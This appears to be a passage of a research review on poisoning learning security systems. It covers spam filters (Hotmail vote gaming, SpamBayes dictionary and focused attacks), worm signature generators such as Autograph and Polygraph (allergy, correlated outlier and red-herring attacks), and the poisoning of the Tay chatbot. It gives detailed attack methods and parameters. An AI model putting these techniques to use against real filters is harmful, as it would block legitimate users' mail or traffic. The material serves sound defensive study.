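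An attacker may want the owner of an intrusion detector to ignore its alarms. Axelsson cites security lore from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because the guards are then used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one. An attacker could create the same complacency by poisoning the detector before breaking in. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the owner's choice in terms of cost. Acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. An ignored detector has suffered an availability violation in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense only if the owner also lets it block what it flags.

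The calculation depends on numbers that Axelsson assumed, and he admits that figures for real intrusion attempts were hard to find. He also concedes that his scenario may not suit some anomaly detectors. For example, a detector that looks for stolen accounts may have many suspicious events to work with in a single intrusion. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and argued that false positives deserve the same close analysis as true positives. Such analysis could help expose poisoning, since false alarms caused by an attacker's data may share features that ordinary mistakes lack.

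Spam filters are vulnerable for a different reason. An owner loses trust in a mail filter because of the harm that losing a single message can do, even when false alarms are a small share of the messages it marks as spam. That share is small because spam is common. In the earlier example of a filter that processed 1,000 messages, 98% of those it marked as spam were spam.

### What attackers have done to real filters

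In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several others over spam sent to Hotmail, its webmail service. Microsoft's account of the case, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand. The complaint described accounts that moved up to 200,000 messages a day from the junk folder to the inbox, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*.

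According to the complaint, one of Mizhen's associates also contacted Microsoft, argued that the messages could not be spam because so many users had rescued them, and persuaded the company to unblock them. If so, the fake votes misled Microsoft's staff as well as its software. These claims came from one side of a lawsuit, but Virus Bulletin (2010), a trade publication on malware and spam, drew the general lesson for developers that spammers can abuse any filter that learns from its users' feedback.

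Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and described an attack they called vote gaming. Spammers used bots to control compromised webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The provider then mislabelled the spam as legitimate, so the IP addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer. Ramachandran and colleagues grouped accounts by their behaviour and identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. This count indicates how much effort the spammers made better than how much spam they got through.

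The best-known attempts on Gmail came several years later. Bursztein reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew its filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which attackers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He adds that some of the most advanced spammer groups tried this regularly. NIST describes several large attempts on Gmail around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails. These may be other incidents, or the same ones with a different date and method. Bursztein's account is closer to the source, since he was one of the people defending the filter. He calls the incidents attempts and does not report that any succeeded.

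The attackers in all these campaigns wanted spam delivered, so they sought false negatives, and none of the campaigns was an attack on availability in the narrow sense. The broad sense could apply only if the votes had made the filter miss spam in general. The defendants in the Hotmail case had no reason to seek that, since they wanted the filter to accept their own messages and were presumably happy for it to keep blocking everyone else's. For the same reason, a single spammer would gain too little from switching the filter off to justify the effort.

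Bursztein does describe attacks in the other direction, which he calls feedback weaponization. Attackers report legitimate users or content as abusive so that the platform penalises them. He shows a black-market post on how to use Google to take out a competitor. If the platform blocks the competitor's content as a result, the attacker has caused an availability violation in the narrow sense.

His most specific example is less convincing. In 2017 a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. They corrupted the stores' data out of hostility, but a low rating doesn't remove an app, and averaging stars involves hardly any learning. The episode is better evidence that people will organise to abuse a feedback system with no prospect of profit.

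NIST lists three real poisoning incidents, and only one ended with the system out of service. That system was Tay, a chatbot rather than a security filter, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with users, who corrupted its behavior so badly that Microsoft took it down in less than a day. This fits the broad sense of availability well, since the poisoning left the system unfit to use. The other two incidents involved Gmail and a malware classification service, where attackers submitted altered samples of a ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it.

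### Do real attackers bother with poisoning?

Many research attacks rely on gradients, which are calculations of how each small change to the data would alter a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, argue that actual attackers get by with much simpler methods, and that security staff are sensible to prioritise defending against those.

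Their main evidence concerns phishing pages, which imitate the login page of a bank or other company to steal passwords. In July 2022 a commercial detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. The tricks were crude. The phishers blurred the company's logo in 23 pages, cropped the image in 20, and left out the company's name in 16. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how the phishers made any given page, but none of the tricks they saw required computing a gradient.

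Before Facebook examines a post's content for spam, it checks whether a script is posting it, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a normal user's. An attacker who fails usually can't tell which check stopped them. A spammer who had fully corrupted the content classifier would still have to pass the other checks.

The third part of their argument concerns the resources an attack requires, which they think researchers often measure badly. In a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages, the winning pair submitted only 320 queries to the detectors but took 42 days, while a lone contestant who finished third used 608 queries and needed 12 days. Counting only queries makes the winners' attack look less demanding. The same caution applies to poisoning papers, which commonly report the share of the training data that an attacker must control. In the Hotmail case,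 the defendants' alleged expense was opening millions of accounts and paying people to click.

Surveys of practitioners suggest that few have made these attacks a priority. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several:

- Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020. Most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, though poisoning was the one that worried them most.
- Bieringer and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers and found that most lacked the understanding to secure their systems, while a third felt insecure about such attacks.
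- Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

Records of incidents were sparse as well. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The research firm Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs crafted to fool a model. In 2025 NIST called poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process.

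This case is persuasive about sophisticated attacks but less so about poisoning. The study of phishing pages looked for disguised inputs, so it could not have detected tampering with the detector's training data. The incident searches didn't use the word "poisoning". The surveys date from 2020 to 2022, so they don't measure what practitioners think now. The low priority practitioners give the problem is also ambiguous evidence, since the developers Bieringer and colleagues studied had neglected it partly because they did not understand it.

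Poisoning in practice also fits the sceptics' description of real attackers fairly well. An attacker needs no mathematics to click "not spam" from a stolen account, and Bursztein notes that criminals routinely buy and sell accounts on black-market forums. NIST's remark about control over training is true of many systems, but the owner of a mail filter gives a little of that control to every user with a reporting button. The evidence doesn't support the idea that criminals calculate the ideal poison for a filter whose workings they cannot see.

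Apruzzese and colleagues also object that a real attacker doesn't want to poison a dataset for its own sake, but may use poisoning to get hostile input past the system. That describes the Hotmail and Gmail campaigns accurately, but it doesn't cover attackers who target availability, such as the bidder and the merchant. They have nothing hostile to deliver and want the system to refuse someone else's harmless input.

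For those two, a system with many layers may be easier to attack than a single filter. A spammer has to get past every layer, but if any layer can block a message on its own, someone who wants a rival's message blocked needs to corrupt only one. How far this holds depends on how the owner combines the layers. Facebook, for example, has a separate stage that decides how to respond to a suspicious result, and it may show the user a puzzle or wait.

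The shortage of recorded cases is also weaker evidence against this kind of attack than against the spammer's. Thousands of people see the spam that a filter lets through, and some complain. But if the filter discards a bid, the sender assumes the buyer wasn't interested and the buyer doesn't know the bid existed, so neither reports a problem.

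## How can spam make a mail filter block legitimate mail?

SpamBayes is a Bayesian mail filter, which means it estimates from past mail how strongly each word points to spam. The programmer Paul Graham popularized the idea in an essay in August 2002, and within two years most widely used filters had a Bayesian component. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. People called this "Bayesian poisoning" and disagreed about whether it worked, partly because they used the phrase for two different attacks.

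A spammer may pad a message with innocent words, hoping they will outweigh the sales pitch and get it past the filter, which is evasion. If the filter catches the message anyway, or the user reports it, those words enter the training data as spam, as they did in the attack on the office mail. This can poison the filter and, unlike evasion, make it block legitimate mail.

### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

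In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming noticed that opinions on the attack matched commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that it worked, while Process Software and Paul Graham, whose systems were Bayesian, claimed that it didn't. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, as he worked on POPFile, another Bayesian filter.

Graham argued in December 2002 that innocent words could outweigh incriminating ones only if they were unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from the recipient's work. These words differ from person to person, and "the spammers have no way of figuring out what they are". This is a good reason to doubt that padding spam with innocent words gets it delivered. It is a weaker defence against poisoning, because that attack works just as well if the message ends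 up in the spam folder, provided that the filter learns from it.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) tested poisoning in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, two years before the attack on worm signatures that begins NIST's history of the subject. They used a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. They added randomly chosen words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to every spam message, 100 in the body and two in the subject line. They then trained a simple Bayesian classifier on nine-tenths of the mail and tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested every message.

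The classifier's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. In a second version, which ignored uninformative words, it fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. These figures imply that the attack about tripled the number of legitimate messages rejected, out of 2,412, from roughly 87 to 235 for the basic classifier and from roughly 28 to 88 for the second version. With the added words, both versions also caught all the spam, up from 99.6%, so the attack did not help spammers get messages through.

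Stern and colleagues didn't consider the attack an immediate danger. They had added the extra words to every spam message, which in practice would require all the most active spammers to cooperate. Each would have a reason to back out, since a message without the added words would be more likely to reach its readers than a competitor's. A filter that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also take a long time to change. In September, however, slides by SpamAssassin (2004) cited the report as evidence of an attack "that does work", provided that spammers chose words close to conversational English and users trained their filters on the results.

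Graham-Cumming reviewed the published tests and concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". But most of those tests measured whether spam got through, and so did his own experiment. He sent a filter thousands of spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word, such as HLAHEJGE. The filter retrained itself on everything it classified. Each extra message added to the spam in its records, so words from real spam appeared in a smaller share of that spam and counted less as evidence of it. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered, and it made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

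"Impractical" is a fair description of that experiment. But only one of the tests in the review, the one by Stern and colleagues, was designed to make a filter reject good mail, and the main obstacle they saw was that spammers would need to cooperate. An attacker who wants to disrupt a single office doesn't need other spammers, because one sender can email the office directly and supply a noticeable share of its spam. Following Graham-Cumming's advice to retrain regularly would even help the attacker, since the attack takes effect at the next retraining.

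### What 100 messages do to the score of a word

The SpamBayes formulas given earlier for a word's raw and smoothed scores let us calculate how far an attack moves those scores. Suppose that the preset value is again 0.5 with a weight of 1, and that the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. An attacker then adds 100 messages, all labelled as spam and all containing the same long list of words, which raises the number of spam messages to 5,100.

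Before the attack, a word on the list that had occurred in ten ham messages and no spam had a raw score of 0. Smoothing raised this to 0.5 / 11, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence of ham. After the attack, the word occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam messages (1.96%) and still in only 0.2% of the ham. Its raw score is now 0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.002), or 0.907, and its smoothed score 0.90. The same calculation for other words on the list gives the following results.

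| Training messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 10 ham, 0 spam | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 100 ham, 0 spam | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 4,500 ham, 4,000 spam | 0.47 | 0.47 |

A word counts as evidence of spam when it appears in a larger share of the spam than of the ham. The attack puts every listed word in at least 1.96% of the spam, so any listed word that occurs in fewer than about 98 of the 5,000 ham messages becomes evidence of spam, however strongly it indicated ham before.

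Most words are that rare. Stern and colleagues cite Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words make up much of any text and a very large number hardly ever occur. An office's rare words include its customers' surnames, the streets it delivers to and the parts it orders. These words best distinguish its mail from spam, and the filter has only a handful of messages as evidence that each one indicates legitimate mail.

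Some common words, like the word in 500 legitimate messages, resist the attack because the filter already has too much evidence that they are legitimate. In a mailing-list thread called *spam on the spambayes list*, a user wondered whether marking a piece of junk sent to the list as spam would turn the filter against the list itself. Another subscriber tried it. The word "spambayes" had appeared in 64 of their legitimate messages, and it still scored only 0.006 after they trained the filter on the junk.

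Other common words, such as "the", occur about equally often in spam and ham, and SpamBayes ignores any token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. After a test in which padding with common words got spam past the filter, Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, told the SpamBayes developers' list that he couldn't see why words that should mostly have been neutral had made such a difference.

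The attacker gains most from words with no history. According to a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, someone could poison a word just before it became common, such as "Fahrenheit" shortly before the release of Michael Moore's film or "Whitewater" early in the Clinton presidency. A commercial attacker might choose the name of a competitor's upcoming product.

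Personal words therefore help a filter resist evasion but can make it vulnerable to poisoning. Graham thought they protected a filter because spammers couldn't guess them, and Stern and colleagues proposed trusting them more than common words for the same reason. But a poisoner doesn't have to guess them if one message can hold nearly all the words there are.

### From words to whole messages

Raising some of the token scores doesn't necessarily get a message blocked. SpamBayes takes at most 150 of the message's tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines their scores by Fisher's method. This method multiplies the scores together and calculates how often random numbers between 0 and 1 would give a smaller product. If they nearly always would, the scores are unusually high and the message looks like spam. The filter then repeats the calculation with each score subtracted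 from 1 to test whether the scores are unusually low. It combines the two results into a message score, which it compares with its default thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9.

Suppose a legitimate message contains ten words that strongly influence its spam score. Some are rare words whose scores the attack raises from 0.05 to 0.90, and the rest are common words whose scores rise only from 0.09 to 0.23. Before the attack, the message scores almost exactly 0, however many of the ten words are rare.

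| Rare words among the ten | Message score after the attack | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | Ham |
| 2 | 0.19 | Unsure |
| 5 | 0.78 | Unsure |
| 7 | 0.97 | Spam |

Two rare words are enough to move the message out of the ham category, although the other eight still indicate ham, and seven are enough to send it to the spam folder. A chatty note between colleagues might get through despite this attack, but an order full of names and part numbers probably wouldn't.

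### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack uses this arithmetic to raise the scores of as many words as possible. They argue that adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Extra words can therefore only help the attacker, so someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word that might occur in it.

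Nelson and colleagues simulated a message containing every possible token, including every misspelling and serial number. They called this the optimal attack and used it as an upper limit, since no real message can contain every token. They also tested two word lists that an attacker could actually send. One was the dictionary of the GNU Aspell spelling checker, with 98,568 words. The other held the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. About 61,000 words were on both lists, but the Usenet list also had the slang and common misspellings that people use in email.

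The mail came from a public test collection of 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages, based on emails from the energy company Enron that became public through legal proceedings against it. Nelson and colleagues drew sample inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and divided each inbox into ten parts. They trained SpamBayes on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, rotating the parts so that every message was tested once. They repeated the procedure with attack messages added to the training data, in amounts from 0.1% to 10%.

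With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training data, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of the legitimate mail. The Aspell list did less damage, while the optimal attack quickly caused nearly all legitimate mail to be labeled as spam. Nelson and colleagues judged that at 1%, most users would gain nothing from the filter, whichever list the attacker used.

Barreno (2008) reports in his dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, that neither the size of the inbox nor the proportion of spam in it made much difference. Size probably matters little because the effect depends on the attacker's share of the spam. Ten attack messages among 500 real spam messages give each listed word the same share, 1.96%, as 100 among 5,000.

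The group's 2010 paper gives a fuller breakdown for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poisoning. That is about ten attack messages.

| Word list in the attack | Legitimate mail delivered | Marked unsure | Marked as spam | Spam marked as spam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

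Under the Usenet attack, more than half of the legitimate mail no longer counts as ham, but only 24% of it goes to the spam folder. How many of the unsure messages a user loses depends on the mail program. Some leave them in the inbox, where the attack has little effect on them. Others move them to a second folder, which the user has to remember to check. The 36% in the 2008 paper covers both verdicts, spam and unsure, so it shouldn't be read as the share of mail that disappeared. Barreno and colleagues nonetheless consider a filter unusable if it marks even 10% of good mail as spam, and by that standard both realistic attacks succeed.

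As the last column shows, the poisoned filter catches more spam than the clean one, because the attack raises the scores of words in all kinds of mail. An owner who judged the filter by the amount of junk in the inbox would think it had improved.

### The focused attack

The bidder described earlier, who wants to block one rival's offer, can use what Nelson and colleagues call the focused attack instead of sending a whole dictionary. The bidder sends the victim spam containing words likely to appear in the offer, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. If bids follow a common template, the bidder can predict more of the text. The spam messages can be short, and they don't affect most other mail.

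Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and simulated attackers who differed in their chance of guessing each word in a target. They then trained the SpamBayes filter on a clean inbox of 5,000 messages plus 300 attack messages containing the guessed words. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter stopped classifying 60% of the targets as legitimate.

The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Barreno's dissertation repeats the 16% for an inbox of 10,000, where the correct figure is 3%. For an attacker who guesses half the words and sends 100 messages to an inbox of 5,000, the 2008 paper reports that 32% of the targets were misclassified, while the dissertation reports nearly 100%.

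Barreno mentions making sure that the technical headers of each attack message, which tell software how to read the body, matched its contents. The 2008 paper doesn't mention this. A filter that misread the bodies would have learned less from them, which may account for the change between the two accounts, but this is a guess because Barreno doesn't explain it.

The figures from 2010 are closer to the dissertation's. They are for inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% poisoning.

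| Share of the target's words guessed | Target delivered | Marked unsure | Marked as spam |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses 30% of the words changes the verdict on 70% of the targets, but the filter sends only 5% of them to the spam folder and marks the others as unsure. A bidder who needs to keep a competing offer from the buyer must therefore know most of its text, or hope that the buyer doesn't check unsure mail before the deadline.

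Partial knowledge does this much damage because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words steeply but lowers those of the target's other words only a little. The other scores fall because each attack message adds to the total amount of spam without containing those words. Similarly, in the ten-word example above, sharply raising the scores of half the words gives the message a score of 0.78, which is well inside the unsure range.

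### Getting the messages into the training data

Both attacks depend on the contamination assumption, which holds whether the filter retrains on all incoming mail or only on mail that people have labelled. Nelson and colleagues also consider a filter that trains only on its own mistakes. The attacker must then write messages that the filter initially misclassifies, which Barreno thinks may not be difficult.

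SpamBayes users often chose the training data themselves. According to the project's FAQ (SpamBayes, 2009), its training web page showed recent messages with the filter's own verdict already selected, so the user only had to correct occasional mistakes. A user who accepted the suggested labels would therefore train the filter on any attack message it had already recognised as spam. Careful users might not train on every message, though. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Meyer (2004) criticised the padding test partly because the researchers seemed to have trained the filter on everything, which he didn't consider good practice.

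According to the same page, new users could expect the filter to classify most mail correctly after about 20 spam and 20 ham messages. A filter at that stage is very easy to poison. With the same settings as before, a word that has occurred in one of the 20 ham messages and no spam scores 0.25. Two attack messages raise its score to 0.61, enough for the filter to treat it as evidence of spam. Stern and colleagues expected new filters to be the most vulnerable, because they have no store of clean mail to offset the attack messages.

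An attacker who could also get messages labelled as ham would find it easier to get spam delivered, but Barreno and colleagues expect this to add little to an attack meant to block good mail. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) adds an attack on SpamBayes that gets spam into the inbox.

### How conspicuous are the attack messages?

The 1% figure counts messages, not words, and a message containing the whole Aspell dictionary is about as long as a novel. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% poisoning, or 204 messages, the Aspell attack contained seven times as many tokens as the clean training set, and the Usenet attack 6.4 times as many. At 1%, the ratios would be about half that. They reply that the number of messages is easier to notice than the number of tokens. That may be true for a person looking at a mailbox, but a program can check the length of a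 message as easily as it can count messages.

One defence is to limit how many words the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000 words, an attacker would have to spread the 90,000 Usenet words over 90 messages, and would need 9,000 messages to make each word appear 100 times. In the earlier example, this would bring the total number of spam messages to 14,000 and raise the score of a word that appears in ten ham messages from 0.05 to 0.78, instead of 0.90, so the attack would still partly work. But the attacker would have to send almost as many messages as the original training set contained. The limit would hardly affect the focused attack, since the words of a single bid fit easily into an ordinary message.

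The experiments also restrict what the attacker can do with headers, the part of a message that records the sender, the route and other technical details. SpamBayes learns from headers as well as the body. In the mailing-list example, several of the strongest signs of legitimate mail were addresses, which a list of ordinary words doesn't affect. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues left the headers of the dictionary messages empty, which is unrealistic, but Barreno describes using headers copied from real spam and reports the same 36%. An attacker with more control over the headers could presumably do more harm.

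Results for SpamBayes don't apply directly to every filter that learns from words. The open-source filter BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use a similar learning method to SpamBayes, and the three differ mainly in how they divide messages into tokens. But SpamAssassin also relies on other checks, so Barreno says the overall effect on it "may be small". The size of the effect depends on how much weight SpamAssassin gives the learned score, and neither he nor his colleagues measured that.

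### The reaction on the SpamBayes mailing list

Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer who co-wrote the 2004 report, sent the paper to the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, found the attack very similar to the one he had helped to test, and said he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. He wondered how big the messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learned from each one. He also thought it might be worth adopting a defence from the paper that rejects training messages if they make the filter less accurate. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he probably already did something like this by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

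Mason's observation is good evidence about the dictionary attack, because someone who worked on spam filters would have found messages as long as novels hard to miss, and a spammer had little to gain by sending them. It is much weaker evidence about the focused attack. A few short junk messages that mention a company and its products look like any other spam, and they go only to the buyer whose mail the attacker wants to disrupt, so anyone studying spam in bulk, including Mason, would have had little chance of noticing them.

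## How are firewalls, worm detectors and malware scanners taught to block harmless traffic and files?

A competitor can also get a company's business traffic blocked by a network filter that learns from traffic, because sending traffic to the filter is as easy as sending junk mail. Researchers first studied this in programs that stop worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. These programs derive signatures from captured traffic. If an attacker supplies some of that traffic, the signature may match harmless requests or fail to match the worm.

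### How Autograph and Polygraph write signatures

Autograph, which Kim and Karp presented in 2004, treats traffic from machines that scan the network as suspicious. Once a machine has tried to contact more than a set number of unused addresses, Autograph stores everything that machine sends to addresses in use. It then cuts this traffic into blocks of bytes and turns the most common blocks into signatures.

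Autograph works on worms that send nearly the same bytes to every victim. A polymorphic worm encrypts or scrambles its code differently in each copy, which leaves no long block for Autograph to find. But each copy must still contain a few fixed bytes to trigger the flaw it exploits. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presented a generator that looks for these bytes and combines several short strings, called tokens, into one signature.

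Polygraph compares a pool of suspicious flows with a pool of innocuous ones, where a flow is the content of one connection. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, describe the three kinds of signature it produces:

- A conjunction signature lists the tokens that all the suspicious flows contain. A new flow matches only if it contains every one of them.
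- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a particular order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score, and a flow matches if its tokens' scores add up to more than a threshold.

The score of a token *t* in a Bayes signature is

λ = log (share of suspicious flows containing *t* / share of innocuous flows containing *t*)

A token that appears in half of the suspicious flows and 1% of the innocuous ones scores 3.9, using natural logarithms. Polygraph then sets a threshold that keeps false positives in the innocuous pool below a preset limit.

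One stray flow in the suspicious pool could ruin a conjunction signature, because that flow might have nothing in common with the worm. Polygraph therefore sorts the flows into clusters before it generates signatures of the first two kinds. It starts with each flow in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature matches the fewest innocuous flows. It stops when any further merger would produce a signature that matches too many of them.

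### The allergy attack

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how an attacker could turn an automatic signature generator into "an active agent for DoS attack" against the network it protects. To attack Autograph, one such generator, the attacker's machine first scans unused addresses until Autograph classifies it as infected. The machine then sends ordinary requests, such as a customer's request for a competitor's order page. Autograph makes a signature from what the requests have in common, in this case the page's address, and the firewall then blocks everyone's requests for that page.

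The attacker can cause an availability violation in the narrow sense without using a worm or breaking into anything. The weakness also seems to extend beyond one program's design, because any generator that judges traffic by its source will treat harmless requests as hostile if they come from a machine that has behaved badly.

One defence is to test each new signature against a collection of normal traffic and discard it if it matches too much. In a second paper, in 2007, Chung and Mok described two advanced allergy attacks that this check cannot stop if the normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice.

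Testing signatures against a collection of old traffic offers limited protection. If a shop opens a page for a new product tomorrow, last month's traffic contains no requests for it, so a signature that blocks the page will pass the test. A page that receives one request in every 50,000 may also be missing from the collection, or may appear so rarely that blocking it stays within the permitted rate of false positives. An attacker could block hundreds of such pages with separate signatures, each of which looks harmless when tested alone. Chung and Mok proposed measuring the damage with a method based on PageRank, Google's way of ranking web pages by the links between them, because a simple count of blocked pages would give a site's front page the same weight as an old press release.

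### The correlated outlier attack

The allergy attack fails if the generator accepts a flow as suspicious only after the flow has been shown to take over a machine. Dynamic taint analysis can show this by tracking data from the network as a server runs and raising an alarm if the data starts to control the program. The method slows the server considerably, so it is better suited to labelling training examples than to filtering all traffic.

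Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that correctly labelled data can still poison a learner. They attacked their own system, Polygraph, using only real worm samples that it had labelled correctly. The attacker controls every byte of a worm sample except the few that the exploit requires, and can use the rest to mislead the learner. The dictionary attack on mail filters exploits the same freedom to add misleading content.

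In the correlated outlier attack, the attacker chooses several strings that usually occur together in a small share of harmless requests, and puts a random selection of them in each copy of the worm. Polygraph's Bayes signature treats the strings as independent evidence, so a harmless request that contains all of them can look more suspicious than the worm.

Suppose that there are ten such strings, each found in 5% of harmless requests, and that each copy of the worm contains three of them. Each string is then six times as common in the worm samples as in harmless traffic. Suppose also that the bytes the worm really needs occur in every copy and in one harmless request in 14,000. Multiplying the ratios, which is equivalent to adding the logarithmic scores, gives these results:

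| Flow | Calculation | Combined ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| A copy of the worm with three strings | 14,000 × 6³ | 3 million |
| A harmless request with all ten strings | 6¹⁰ | 60 million |

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm will also block the harmless requests. More generally, let the attacker use α strings and put a fraction β of them in each copy. If *q* is the share of harmless requests that contain each string, and *w* the share that contain the worm's essential bytes, the attack works when *q* is less than β and

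(β / q)^(α(1 − β)) ≥ 1 / w

In the example, the left side is 6⁷, or about 280,000, and the right side is 14,000. The attacker cannot see the innocuous pool and has to guess what it contains, but can misjudge the frequencies by a fair margin and still succeed. Newsome and colleagues suggest choosing a type of request that makes up a small but significant share of traffic, such as 5%, and has several features that other requests lack.

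If Polygraph's false-positive limit is 1%, it cannot accept a signature that blocks 5% of harmless requests, so it raises the threshold and misses every copy of the worm. If the strings occur together in only 0.5% of harmless requests, Polygraph keeps the lower threshold and blocks those requests. The limit caps the harmless traffic that one signature can block, but 0.5% may be enough for an attacker who wants to block one kind of request.

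Newsome and colleagues consider either result a win for the attacker, and they note that an attacker who chose the strings carefully could launch "a very targeted denial-of-service attack". Collecting more worm samples doesn't help, because the new samples contain the same strings in the same proportions. They implemented other attacks in the paper, but their conclusions about this one rest on calculations of when its conditions hold.

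An attacker can also start poisoning the innocuous pool before having a worm. Polygraph's designers had proposed building the pool from old traffic, recorded before anyone could have known about the flaw that the worm exploits. This keeps out the worm's essential bytes but not the attacker's chosen strings, which are unrelated to the flaw. An attacker could invent strings that normal traffic never contains and send them in harmless requests for months. The attacker would then have a better idea of how common the strings are in the pool.

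### Red herrings that let the worm through

*Paragraph* also describes red herring attacks, which cause false negatives. The attacker adds extra strings to the worm so that Polygraph will include them in a conjunction signature, which matches only flows that contain every string in it. Later copies of the worm can leave out some of the extra strings and escape detection.

In the dropped red herring attack, every early copy of the worm contains all 400 of the attacker's strings. Nothing in these copies shows that the strings are dispensable, so Polygraph includes them in the signature. As soon as the signature is in use, the worm drops one string, and the signature misses every new copy. Once Polygraph has processed a copy without that string and corrected the signature, the worm drops another, and it can do this 400 times in total.

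The randomised version is simpler because the worm doesn't need to know when a new signature appears. Each copy includes each string with probability *p*. After Polygraph has collected *s* samples, some strings will have appeared in all of them by chance and will be in the signature. The expected share of new copies that escape is

F = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

With 400 strings, a probability of 0.995 and 100 samples, about 242 strings remain in the signature, and 70% of new copies lack at least one of them. Newsome and colleagues tested this with a real exploit for the ATPhttpd web server. They replaced the 800 bytes of padding that the exploit already needed with 400 two-byte strings. The measured false negatives agreed with the formula.

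They then estimated how far a worm could spread, assuming a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 addresses that the defenders monitor. A worm that chooses addresses at random reaches about 1,000 vulnerable machines for every monitored address. Without either attack, Polygraph needs five samples to write a correct signature, and by then the worm has infected about 5,000 machines, or 0.5%. With the dropped red herring attack, Polygraph needs 400 samples. By then the worm has reached vulnerable machines about 400,000 times, but some were already infected, so it has infected about 330,000 machines, or 33%. With the randomised attack, it infects 30.5%. The model favours the defenders because it assumes that every corrected signature reaches every machine instantly.

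Neither version of the attack blocks legitimate traffic, because the signatures are too specific to match it. Both versions also fail against Polygraph's Bayes signatures. Extra strings that never occur in harmless traffic only raise the worm's score, and Polygraph sets its threshold from harmless traffic. The correlated outlier attack succeeds because it uses strings that do occur in harmless traffic.

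### Noise injection

Perdisci and colleagues attacked Polygraph in the same year by adding decoys to its suspicious pool. Each time their worm tries to infect a machine, it also sends that machine at least one fake flow, which looks much like the worm but lacks the bytes needed for the exploit. Autograph's method would store both because they come from the same scanning machine. A honeypot would also store both.

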